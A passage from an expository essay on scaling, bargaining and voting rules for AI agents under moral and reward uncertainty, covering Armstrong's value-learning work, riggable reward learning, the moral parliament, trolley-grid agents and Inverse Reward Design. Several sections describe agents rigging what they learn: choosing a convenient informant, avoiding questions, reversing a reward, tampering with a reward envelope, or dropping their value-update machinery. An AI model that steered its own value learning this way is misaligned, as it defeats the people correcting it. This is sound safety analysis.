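An agent that recalculates its scale whenever it learns something can disagree with its own earlier plans. Suppose the assistant uses range normalization and expects to adopt plan B. It gives up 0.5 points of comfort to reserve a contractor. The next day the inspectors forbid plan E, r falls from 10 to 5, and the assistant gives up another 0.5 points to cancel the contract and adopt plan A. Each sacrifice is worthwhile on the scale it uses that day. But the residents end up with plan A and a comfort score of 9, when they could have had the same plan with a score of 10.

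An assistant with more foresight would expect the change and try to prevent it. While r is 10, plan B is ahead of plan A by 0.64 on average, so the assistant would give up as much as 0.89 points of the residents' comfort to commit to plan B before the inspectors arrive, so that its own future scale couldn't change the choice.

Some rules also rescale when only the credences change. The random-dictator rule gives a more probable hypothesis a larger scale factor. Under this rule, a complaint that is four times as likely if privacy matters multiplies the ratio of the two weights by 16 instead of 4. Armstrong's *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* sets these problems aside by assuming that the agent never sees evidence that changes its credences. Fixing the scale in advance removes the problems, but the agent must then keep a scale based partly on options it now knows are impossible.

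### What it is worth to ask

Even a fixed scale affects how much an agent is willing to give up to learn what people want. Suppose the assistant could ask a question that would reveal for certain which hypothesis is true. It would then choose plan A if the answer were comfort and plan B if it were privacy, for an average of 0.72 × 10 + 0.28r = 7.2 + 0.28r. Without asking, it can get 7.2 from plan A or 5.04 + 0.28r from plan B. The value of asking is therefore

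the smaller of 0.28r and 2.16,

measured in comfort points. The two amounts are equal at the threshold of 7.71. Below it, the assistant would otherwise choose plan A, and asking protects the residents' privacy if that is what matters. Above it, the assistant would otherwise choose plan B, and asking saves 3 points of comfort if privacy doesn't matter.

Suppose asking is as bad as losing 1 comfort point under either hypothesis. The assistant will then ask only if r is above about 3.57. If the designers set r at 3, it will choose plan A without asking. Setting r too low therefore makes the assistant more willing to sacrifice privacy and less willing to check whether privacy matters.

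A high r can also discourage the assistant from asking intrusive questions. If asking sacrifices half of the privacy at stake under hypothesis 2, the expected loss is 0.14r. When r is above about 15.4, this loss exceeds the 2.16 points the assistant could gain, so it chooses plan B without asking.

### When the agent can choose its own lesson

So far the answer has depended only on what the residents want. Now suppose the assistant can choose whom to ask. It knows that the cook will say only comfort matters and the nurse will say only privacy does, and its designers have programmed it to believe the first person it asks. It scores itself by whichever hypothesis it ends up believing. Asking the cook leads to plan A and a score of 10, while asking the nurse leads to plan B and a score of r. The assistant therefore prefers to ask the nurse whenever r exceeds 10, regardless of its original credences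 of 0.72 and 0.28.

The zero points now matter too. Adding 100 to every privacy score made no difference when the credences were fixed. Now it raises the score for asking the nurse by 100 and leaves the score for asking the cook unchanged. An assistant that scores privacy as 100 or 101 instead of 0 or 1 will ask the nurse, even though r is only 1.

Range normalization, which scores the worst plan 0 and the best 1, would make the assistant indifferent between the cook and the nurse. But while the assistant is uncertain, its best plan averages only 0.784. Becoming certain of either hypothesis would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.216, so the assistant would value a confident answer even from someone it knew to be guessing.

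Armstrong's 2015 paper describes two ways such a preference can arise. His agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it gives cake and death equal chances of being what is valuable. The simpler error is to judge later actions by present credences. If the agent asks which is valuable and hears "cake", it will bake a cake, which its present credences value at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, valued at 1.5. Asking therefore averages 1, but killing without asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If it judged each action by the values it would hold after the answer, asking would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

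That correction doesn't help if the agent already knows that the programmers will say "cake" but keeps its even credences until they do. It will prefer not to ask, because asking will lead it to bake one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant lets it cause three deaths, worth 1.5. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up some utility to hear the answer.

### Preventing the agent from steering what it learns

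Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, its expected future credence in each utility function must equal its present credence. The agent can still change its mind, but it can't predict in which direction. If it knew the programmers would say "cake", it would already have to believe that "cake" was the right answer.

This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, doesn't yet know which, and will find out before it acts. While its credence is evenly split, it will make three of the easier one and score 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder one is valuable, it will make one and score 1, so it avoids the source, even though its expected credence in each utility function stays at one half. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including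 which thing is easier to make. An agent that met this stronger condition would have no reason to avoid learning. He concedes that it isn't clear how to build one, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

His other remedy compensates the agent for changes in its values. When an instruction switches it from utility function u to v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails),

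where E stands for the expected value. The agent must always give the instruction a tiny chance of failing, so that the last term has a meaning. If the assistant expects 10 from comfort and r from privacy, its score after switching to privacy is the privacy score minus r plus 10. It expects 10 whether or not it switches, for any r and any zero point.

The compensated agent acts only on u before the switch and only on v afterwards. It has no reason to cause or prevent the switch, but it also has no reason to prepare for v. Just before switching to privacy, the care-home assistant would destroy all future privacy for another hundredth of a point of comfort. Armstrong also notes that such an agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, or might build other agents without that machinery.

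*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) returns to the problem for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. It calls a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. The paper's example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will say "banker", which yields a reward of 10, and the father will say "doctor", which yields 1. The child asks the mother, and still does so if asking her loses 1 point on either reward function, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. In that case, asking the father would have given a higher reward under both functions.

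The paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty, as the child does. An affine relabelling replaces the reward functions with others while preserving weighted averages, and it can change both scales and zero points. An agent with a riggable process may therefore behave well only because its designers happened to choose a convenient scale.

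Unriggable processes can still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and it gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gains when its opponent wins. Either way, each reward function has a one-half chance, so the average doesn't change. But losing at chess is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward. To rule this out, they require the process to be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent only discovers them.

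Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the agent is instead told to maximize the reward that someone would have written had the designers never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid containing two parents, some money worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct because its default policy was to walk to her. The ordinary agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it reached first, and stayed evenly split if it asked neither. The table compares the two agents' best policies, with the correct reward calculated from what the mother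 would say.

| What the agent knows | Ordinary agent, by its own score | Ordinary agent, correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it refused to ask either parent and took the money. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer. The theory predicts these faults. However, the experiment defines the mother's answer as correct, so it can't show that designers would know which counterfactual to choose in a real case.

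For the care home, the designers could define the true hypothesis by what residents would have said in a survey if the assistant had never existed. The assistant would gain nothing by coaching them or choosing between the cook and the nurse. The zero points would cancel again, and r would affect only the choice of plan and the value of learning the answer. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle the details in advance. If a resident came to care about privacy only after living under plan A, the assistant could not take that into account.

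## Bargaining and voting among hypotheses

The normalization rules all give the care-home assistant a value of r, the number of comfort points that privacy is worth. Other rules treat the hypotheses as voters or negotiators. These rules never add a comfort score to a privacy score, so the assistant can choose a plan without a value of r.

### Favourites and rankings

The simplest of these rules is to act on the hypothesis with the highest credence, which is comfort, so the assistant chooses plan A. It would still choose A even if plan B kept the residents' privacy and lost only a hundredth of a comfort point. The rule's choice also depends on how the designers divide up the hypotheses, as it did when Sophie split utilitarianism in two. If the care home's designers divided comfort into warmth, quiet and good food, with a credence of 0.24 each, privacy would have the highest credence at 0.28.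 The assistant might then choose plan E, which provides no comfort, because B, D and E are equally good for privacy.

A close relative of this rule picks the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which permits only the pie, because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30 per cent to a view that counts pigs but not clams and so permits only the linguine, and 10 per cent to a view that counts all animals and so permits only the curry. She gives the other 20 per cent to a rule against pork, which permits both the linguine and the curry. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, but the linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Neither method accounts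 for how wrong it would be to harm a pig or a clam.

The Borda count uses each hypothesis's full ranking of the options. An option's score under a hypothesis is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the agent averages these scores, weighted by its credence in each hypothesis. According to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill proposed the Borda count as a principled way to get numbers from a theory that only ranks options. In the care home, plan A scores 4 for comfort and −3 for privacy, for a weighted average of 2.04. Plan B scores 2 for each and averages 2.00, so the assistant chooses A.

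The count discards the sizes of the gaps between options. Plan B would score the same with a comfort of 9.99 or 5.01. Irrelevant options also affect the result. If a second contractor offered plan E, plan B would average 2.72 and plan A 2.48, and the assistant would switch to B. Theories that only rank options have no gaps to discard, but the assistant's hypotheses contain more information than a ranking, and bargaining theory can use it.

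### The Nash bargaining solution

In a bargaining problem, several people can all gain by reaching an agreement, but they prefer different agreements. The disagreement point is what each of them gets if the talks fail. In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a later version of his rule, with moral theories as the bargainers. The agent chooses the x that maximizes

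(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ,

where pᵢ is the credence in hypothesis i and dᵢ is the utility of the disagreement point on that hypothesis. Here x can be a single option or a lottery between options, but no hypothesis may rank it below the disagreement point.

The scale factors cancel. Suppose someone replaces each uᵢ with kᵢuᵢ + bᵢ. The disagreement utility dᵢ becomes kᵢdᵢ + bᵢ, so the constant bᵢ drops out of the difference and the gain becomes kᵢ(uᵢ(x) − dᵢ). The whole product is then

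(k₁^p₁ × … × kₙ^pₙ) × (the original product).

The first bracket doesn't contain x, so the same option or lottery still has the highest product. For example, scoring privacy out of 10 multiplies every product by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Splitting a hypothesis into two identical versions with half the weight each doesn't change the choice either, because a gain to the power 0.14, multiplied by itself, equals the gain to the power 0.28.

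In the care home, the assistant again only needs to consider plans A and B, this time including lotteries between them. If λ is the probability of plan A, the expected comfort is 7 + 3λ and the expected privacy is 1 − λ. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0), the worst comfort and privacy scores among the five plans. The assistant maximizes

(7 + 3λ)^0.72 × (1 − λ)^0.28.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.72 × 3 / (7 + 3λ) = 0.28 / (1 − λ), so λ = 1/15. The assistant chooses plan A with probability 6.7 per cent and plan B with probability 93.3 per cent.

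### Choosing the disagreement point

For a general disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the same calculation gives

λ = 0.72 × (1 − d₂) − 0.28 × (7 − d₁) / 3.

If the result is negative, the assistant chooses B for certain, and if it is above 1, it chooses A for certain.

| Disagreement point | Comfort | Privacy | Probability of plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D, if the home already follows it | 5 | 1 | 0% |
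| Worst scores among the five plans | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Average of the five plans | 5.4 | 0.6 | 13.9% |
| Plan C, if the home already follows it | 5 | 0 | 53.3% |
| Worst scores among plans A and B | 7 | 0 | 72% |

The designers no longer have to choose r, but they have to choose a row of this table. Firms and unions can often work out what will happen if they fail to agree, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They suggest several candidates, including the worst available score on each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery that follows each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to its credence.

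Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a reason to calculate the worst scores only from the Pareto frontier, which is the set of options that can't be improved on for one theory without making things worse for another. They give the example of a grant-maker who receives three reasonable applications and a fourth that proposes to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. The fourth shouldn't affect the choice among the others, and it can't if the disagreement point excludes it. In the care home, this version would prevent the assistant's choice from changing when plan E is removed or copied. But it would also stop the stakes from affecting any choice between two options. They prove that each option's probability then equals the credence in the theory that prefers it. The assistant would still give plan A a 72 per cent chance if plan B had a comfort score of 9.99.

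Using the home's current plan is easier to justify when the hypotheses concern what the residents want, because it guarantees that the expected result is no worse than the present on any hypothesis. But it also gives a lot of power to whoever chose that plan. For example, if the home already follows plan D, the assistant must choose plan B. If it follows plan C, which is just as comfortable but lacks privacy, the assistant becomes slightly more likely than not to choose plan A.

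The choice of disagreement point can even bring back fanaticism. At a credence of 0.001 in privacy and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the assistant gives plan A a probability of 99.7 per cent, whether privacy is worth 1 or 3,000. But if failing to agree would leave the residents with a comfort score of −2,990, the assistant chooses plan B for certain. Plan B already improves on that score by 2,997 points, so the 3 more points from plan A hardly affect the product. This 2,997 is also the value of r above which privacy dominated the average.

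The rule also works properly only if the assistant can choose lotteries over plans. If it could choose only among the five plans themselves, plan A's product, measured from (0, 0), would be zero because plan A gains nothing for privacy. The assistant would then choose plan B even if its credence in privacy were one in a billion.

### What the product rewards

Bargaining tends to favour options that do fairly well on every theory. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, three options have values (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), bargaining selects the middle option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. Range normalization gives the same result here, so a preference for good compromises isn't by itself a reason to bargain.

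The Nash solution and a weighted average differ when a compromise is no better than a mixture of the extremes. James can divide a charitable budget between fighting poverty and helping animals, but he is unsure how the two compare. If each pound does equal good within each cause, he maximizes a weighted average by giving everything to one of them, unless he is indifferent. The Nash solution, with the worst result for each theory as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to his credences, which many people find attractive.

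However, James would satisfy the rule equally well by tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole budget to the winner. The gains in the product are expected utilities, so a half chance of the whole budget counts the same as half the budget for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy with the coin. The care-home assistant likewise ranks a lottery above both of the plans in it, which violates Independence, even though the residents will end up with one plan or the other.

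Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is that the answer depends on how many decisions the agent considers at once. For example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell below lists the utilitarian value, then the common-sense value.

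| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over the two choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both choices together, she reduces extinction risk and lets two die, which is worth 9 on both theories. An averaging agent with a fixed exchange rate avoids this difficulty because it can add up the values of separate decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging, though they think someone especially worried about fanaticism could reasonably disagree.

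### Geometric averaging

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Nash bargaining with other methods that tend to maximize a geometric average. A geometric average raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, so maximizing it is the same as maximizing the average logarithm. These methods include Kelly betting, in which a gambler chooses her stakes to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth.

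A geometric average of utilities across hypotheses is the Nash product with every disagreement utility set at zero, an assumption that a later post, *unpacking geometric rationality*, makes explicit. The choice of plan therefore depends on where the zero point is. If the designers scored privacy as 100 if lost and 101 if kept, and left the disagreement utility at zero, the assistant would choose plan A with certainty, because losing privacy would reduce the privacy factor by only about 1 per cent.

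The method does have a connection with averaging. From (0, 0), the assistant's lottery yields 7.2 comfort points and 0.933 units of privacy. If we rescale the hypotheses so that each of these gains counts as 1, r is 7.2/0.933, or about 7.71. That is exactly the exchange rate at which plans A and B tie, so no option has a higher average than the lottery, and an agent that maximized the average on this scale could accept it. An agent that maximized the smallest gain could accept it too, because raising one gain above 1 means lowering the other below 1.

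The figure of 7.71 comfort points is the rate at which an agent with these credences would be indifferent, so every disagreement point that leads to a true lottery between A and B implies it. It doesn't show that privacy is worth that much. If the credence in privacy fell to 0.001, the implied rate would rise to 2,997. A bargaining agent that recalculates as it learns therefore lacks the fixed exchange rate that protects an averaging agent from Gustafsson's objection.

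### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises, and the person acts on their decision. Newberry and Ord develop the idea in detail. In their version, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

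The imagined lottery gives even a large majority a reason to negotiate, because each vote for an option it dislikes seems to raise that option's chances. The lottery is a deception and is never held, so the agent avoids the danger of a real one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes an agent with 0.1 per cent credence in a theory that favours an action that is catastrophic under every other theory. If the agent picked a theory at random at every step, it would almost certainly take that action eventually.

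Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the lentil curry, because sixty of its hundred delegates oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. This is a guess about how the delegates would negotiate, and the care home example shows how much the outcome can depend on such a guess. The care home's parliament has 72 delegates for comfort and 28 for privacy, and without negotiation plan A wins by 72 votes to 28. But the privacy delegates could threaten to vote for plan E instead of plan B at no loss to themselves, which would lower the comfort score that the comfort delegates expect from the lottery from 9.16 to 7.2. It would be worth the comfort delegates moving as many as 65 of their own votes to plan B to bring those 28 votes back to it. Plan A wins if they move fewer than 22 votes and plan B wins if they move more, but the rules of the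 parliament don't determine how many they move.

Newberry and Ord also argue that averaging is bad at finding compromises. Suppose three options have values of (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5) under two theories. A weighted average will never choose the third option, whatever the scale factors, even though each of the others is barely acceptable under one theory. A parliament could choose it. But a fair coin toss between the first two options has an expected value of 5.5 under both theories, which is higher than the compromise's 5. Someone who prefers the compromise must care about something that neither theory's utility function includes.

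Like normalization, the parliament can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when it considers options two at a time. Newberry and Ord accept that this is a major theoretical defect. A single session covering every decision in a person's life would avoid it, but nobody could work out what that session would decide. Newberry and Ord suggest that the parliament may still be easier to use than an expected value calculation. This is plausible for a person deciding what to eat for dinner, but a programmer would need far more exact rules.

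### Trolley problems on a grid

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman wrote such rules and tested them in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, whose main version appeared in 2021. Their agents move around small grids based on the trolley problem. In the first version, a trolley is heading towards a group of 1 to 10 people, and the agent can stand on a switch to divert it onto a side track with one person on it. A second version puts two people on the side track and lets the agent stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. A third adds a "doomsday" action to the first. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the values for each moral theory by hand.

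| Version | What the agent does | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trolley | Diverts the trolley into one person | −1 | −1 |
| Single trolley | Lets it hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Double trolley | Pushes the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double trolley | Diverts the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double trolley | Lets it hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Diverts the trolley into one person | −1 | −1 |
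| Doomsday | Lets it hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Triggers doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Here utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes. Averaging these numbers directly has the usual problem that the decision depends on how each theory's values are scaled. With equal credences, an agent facing the single trolley diverts it when X is above 2. Multiplying the deontological values by ten raises that threshold to 11.

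The first of their two methods, Nash voting, gives each theory its own neural network and an equal budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step, each network casts votes of any size for or against each move. The agent multiplies each network's votes by its credence in that network's theory and makes the move with the highest total. It then subtracts the absolute size of each network's votes from that network's budget. Training adjusts each network to get the best results for its own theory, given how the other votes. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing only its own votes, and is distinct from the Nash bargaining solution.

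Ecoffet and Lehman apply the credences to the votes because applying them to the budgets can make the result depend on how one divides up the theories. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget. A theory with a budget of 0.4 can then cast a vote of √0.4, or about 0.63, and loses to a theory with a budget of 0.6, which can cast about 0.77. If we split the first theory into two identical versions with budgets of 0.2 each, their combined vote is 2√0.2, or about 0.89, and they win.

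Their other method, variance voting, replaces strategic votes with each theory's actual values. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total value that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its combined policy. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the k available actions. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ pᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where σᵢ² is the average, over the states the agent visits, of

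(1/k) · Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent to everything. Variance voting is variance normalization for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, so it puts the theories on a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman show that, under strong simplifying assumptions, Nash voting with a squared cost becomes variance voting if the votes must match the theories' values.

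In the single trolley problem, the stakes did not affect the outcome of Nash voting. The theory with more credence won whether X was 2 or 10, because each network used all its votes on the one decision that mattered. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row on one budget of votes, without knowing how many people the second would threaten, the networks saved some votes if the first decision had low stakes. Under variance voting, the outcome depended on the number of people even with a single trolley, because σᵢ² is an average over many episodes with different values of X. Scaling each episode separately would have made the two theories' stakes equal every time.

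Diverting the trolley in the double problem is a natural compromise, since it harms only two people and avoids pushing anyone. Apart from minor errors, Nash voting never chose it, because whichever theory had more credence could outvote the other and get its preferred option. The agent sometimes compromised when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without information about which of several theories they would face. Variance voting compromised when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose.

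Adding the doomsday action reversed the comparison. Neither theory would ever recommend it, and it had no effect on Nash voting, but under variance voting it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. A rough calculation that treats the outcomes as the options shows why. With equal credences and no doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. Adding doomsday multiplies the standard deviation by about 54 for utilitarianism but only 9 for deontology, which raises the threshold to about 32. Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but it would fail if the agent gave even a tiny credence to a theory that favoured doomsday.

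Another experiment revealed a fault that could affect any system that combines separately trained value functions. To push the large man, the agent first had to lie to a guard. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates each theory's values as if that theory alone would choose every later move. Utilitarianism therefore voted strongly for the lie, because its estimates assumed it would also choose the next move, but it then often lost the vote on pushing the man. When that happened, the agent lied and saved nobody, which was worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism. The fault almost disappeared when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the values on the moves the combined agent would actually make.

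These are toy environments with two theories, a handful of outcomes and credences set by hand. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once. Nash voting was often unstable, and for the unstable experiments they chose the training snapshot they thought best represented the equilibrium. They also constructed a case in which their variance-voting algorithm can never settle, because each policy changes the variances to favour the other. Readers can check most of the explanations for the failures by hand, which makes them more convincing than the exact boundaries in the results.

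### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil (2026) return to averaging but adjust the credences separately for each action. They offer a formal framework and don't train a model. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. Its credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Because the robot has little time to predict who will need the insulin, Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism a reliability of only 0.1 for that action. One of their rules replaces each credence with the theory's reliability if that is lower, then rescales the results to add up to one. For saving the insulin, this turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for saving the patient don't change.

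Utilitarianism values saving the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, while deontology values them at 0 and 3. The adjusted averages are 0.2 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have done so without the adjustment, because the original credences give averages of 0.6 and 1.2. If deontology had valued the patient at 1, the original averages would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the adjustment would have changed the robot's choice. The example therefore still relies on an exchange rate between the theories, and Szabo and Modgil leave open how to set it.

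The result of their method also depends on the zero points. Adding 5 to both deontological values raises the insulin's average by 4, to 4.2, and the patient's by only 2, to 3.2, so the robot saves the insulin.

The same effect explains how the method can reject an action that every theory prefers. In Szabo and Modgil's example, one theory assigns two rooms values of 1 and 0, and another assigns them 4 and 3. Both theories prefer the first room, but the second wins by 2.61 to 2.2 because the theory with the larger numbers has more credence there. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's values makes the first room win by 1 to 0. Szabo and Modgil's comparison with Simpson's paradox is therefore persuasive only if the two theories share both a zero point and a unit, and preferences among lotteries don't determine either one.

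## Scales and zero points in learned reward functions

Zero points don't affect the choices of an agent that averages over fixed hypotheses, but designers of reward-learning systems often want more caution than averaging provides. The simplest cautious rule scores each option by its lowest value under any hypothesis and picks the option with the highest score. This worst-case rule compares values from different hypotheses directly, so its choice can depend on their zero points as well as their scale factors.

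### Planning for the worst case

With privacy scored as 0 or 1, plan A's lowest score is 0, and plans B and D each have a lowest score of 1. The care-home assistant chooses B because it is more comfortable than D. If the designers add 20 to every privacy score, each plan's lowest score becomes its comfort score, and the assistant chooses A by 10 to 7. If they subtract 20 instead, privacy is the lowest score for every plan. Plans B, D and E then tie at −19, and comfort can only break the tie. The hypotheses express the same preferences in all three cases.

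A larger scale factor can reduce a hypothesis's influence. Suppose the designers score lost privacy as 1 and kept privacy as 2, so that plan B wins by 2 to 1. Multiplying both scores by ten makes them 10 and 20. Plan A's lowest score is now 10 and plan B's is 7, so the assistant chooses plan A and gives up the residents' privacy. This rule also ignores credences, so a hypothesis with a credence of 0.001 can determine the choice as easily as one with 0.72.

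One way to fix the zero points is to pick a reference plan and score it as zero under both hypotheses. The table shows the result for each possible reference plan, where r is the number of comfort points that privacy is worth. The assistant breaks ties by comfort.

| Reference plan | Lowest score of plan A | Lowest score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | A |
| B | −r | 0 | B |
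| C | 0 | the smaller of 2 and r | B |
| D | −r | 0 | B |
| E | −r | 0 | B |

The choice in each row is the same for every positive r. The agent chooses whichever of A and B is the reference, because the other plan is worse than the reference under one hypothesis.

### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this difficulty in *Inverse Reward Design* while trying to protect robots from their designers' oversights. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for those terrains but forgets that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that follows her function literally may drive into the lava.

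Their remedy is to treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she is likely to write a function if it produces good behaviour in the settings she had in mind:

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ).

Here v is the list of weights that Alice wrote for the features of the terrain, and w is the list of weights that expresses what she truly wants. The vector φ gives the average count of each feature the robot would encounter if it optimized v in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a posterior over w. If the training environment has no lava, two candidates for w that differ only in their weight on lava make Alice's choice of v equally likely, so the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

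Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features of every training path does not change this posterior, so zero points cause trouble only when the robot plans. A robot that maximized average reward under the posterior would ignore its uncertainty about lava. The paper's robot instead samples weight lists from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them. Credence has a rough influence on the plan because it affects which hypotheses are sampled. In ten draws, a hypothesis with a credence of 0.28 appears at least once about 96 per cent of the time, and one with a credence of 0.001 about 1 per cent of the time.

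The experiments take place in Lavaland, a grid of terrain squares. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps are 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. In the simpler versions, the robot has a sensor reading for each kind of terrain. In the harder versions, it sees only 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer's reward in these harder versions is 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the robot enters lava.

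The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no sensor for lava. It also avoided squares where one sensor's reading matched the target and another's matched grass. Both robots did worse when Alice based her reward on a terrain classifier's output. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square as the target. The cautious robot did worse because the classifier's output isn't a linear function of the raw numbers, which made it harder to infer a linear reward that matched the intended behaviour and to judge how uncertain that reward was.

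An appendix explains why the robot needs a reference point. Suppose it must choose between two actions and someone shifts the features so that the second action has a value of zero on every hypothesis. The robot will then take the second action unless the first is better on all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, since the zero values of feature encodings are usually arbitrary. They compare three references:

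- The robot's starting state. If the robot is very unsure about everything else, it stays where it is.
- The average features of the path it would have taken in training. An unsure robot tries to reproduce familiar behaviour.
- The logarithm of the sum of exp(value) over all available paths, calculated separately for each hypothesis. This adjusts for how much reward is available on that hypothesis.

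If the assistant applies the last of these to the care home's five plans, it chooses plan A when r is below about 1.86 and plan B when r is higher. This method removes the arbitrary constants, but the choice still depends on the scale.

The second reference worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a path like those it knew. They expect the right reference to depend on the situation. Taking the worst case separately at each step brought a larger improvement. When the worst case is taken over a whole path, a single sampled hypothesis has to assign low reward to every terrain at once. When it is taken at each step, the robot can use a low reward for lava from one hypothesis and a low reward for grass from another. This helps when the sample is small, but the robot may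 end up planning against a combination of rewards that matches no single hypothesis.

The paper also acknowledges that a robot that avoids whatever it doesn't recognize will avoid good things too, "like a giant pot of gold", and suggests asking the designer further questions. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built a version that does this. The system collects environments in batches and asks a person which of several reward functions works best in each, so that the robot can learn about features that were absent from training. Until it has learned enough, the robot plans using either the worst-case reward or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance across hypotheses.

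An agent's choice can still depend on zero points when it penalizes variance. Suppose the care-home assistant subtracts half the variance from each plan's average score, with privacy scored as 0 or 1 and the usual credences. Plan D scores 3.88 − 1.61 = 2.27 and plan B scores 5.32 − 3.63 = 1.69, so the assistant prefers D, even though B is more comfortable and keeps privacy equally well. B's extra comfort widens the gap between its two scores, which raises the penalty by more than it raises the average. If the designers add 10 to every privacy score, plan A scores 10 on both hypotheses, so its variance is zero and the assistant chooses it. Doubling all the scores can also change the ranking, because it doubles the averages but quadruples the variances.

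### Regret and baselines

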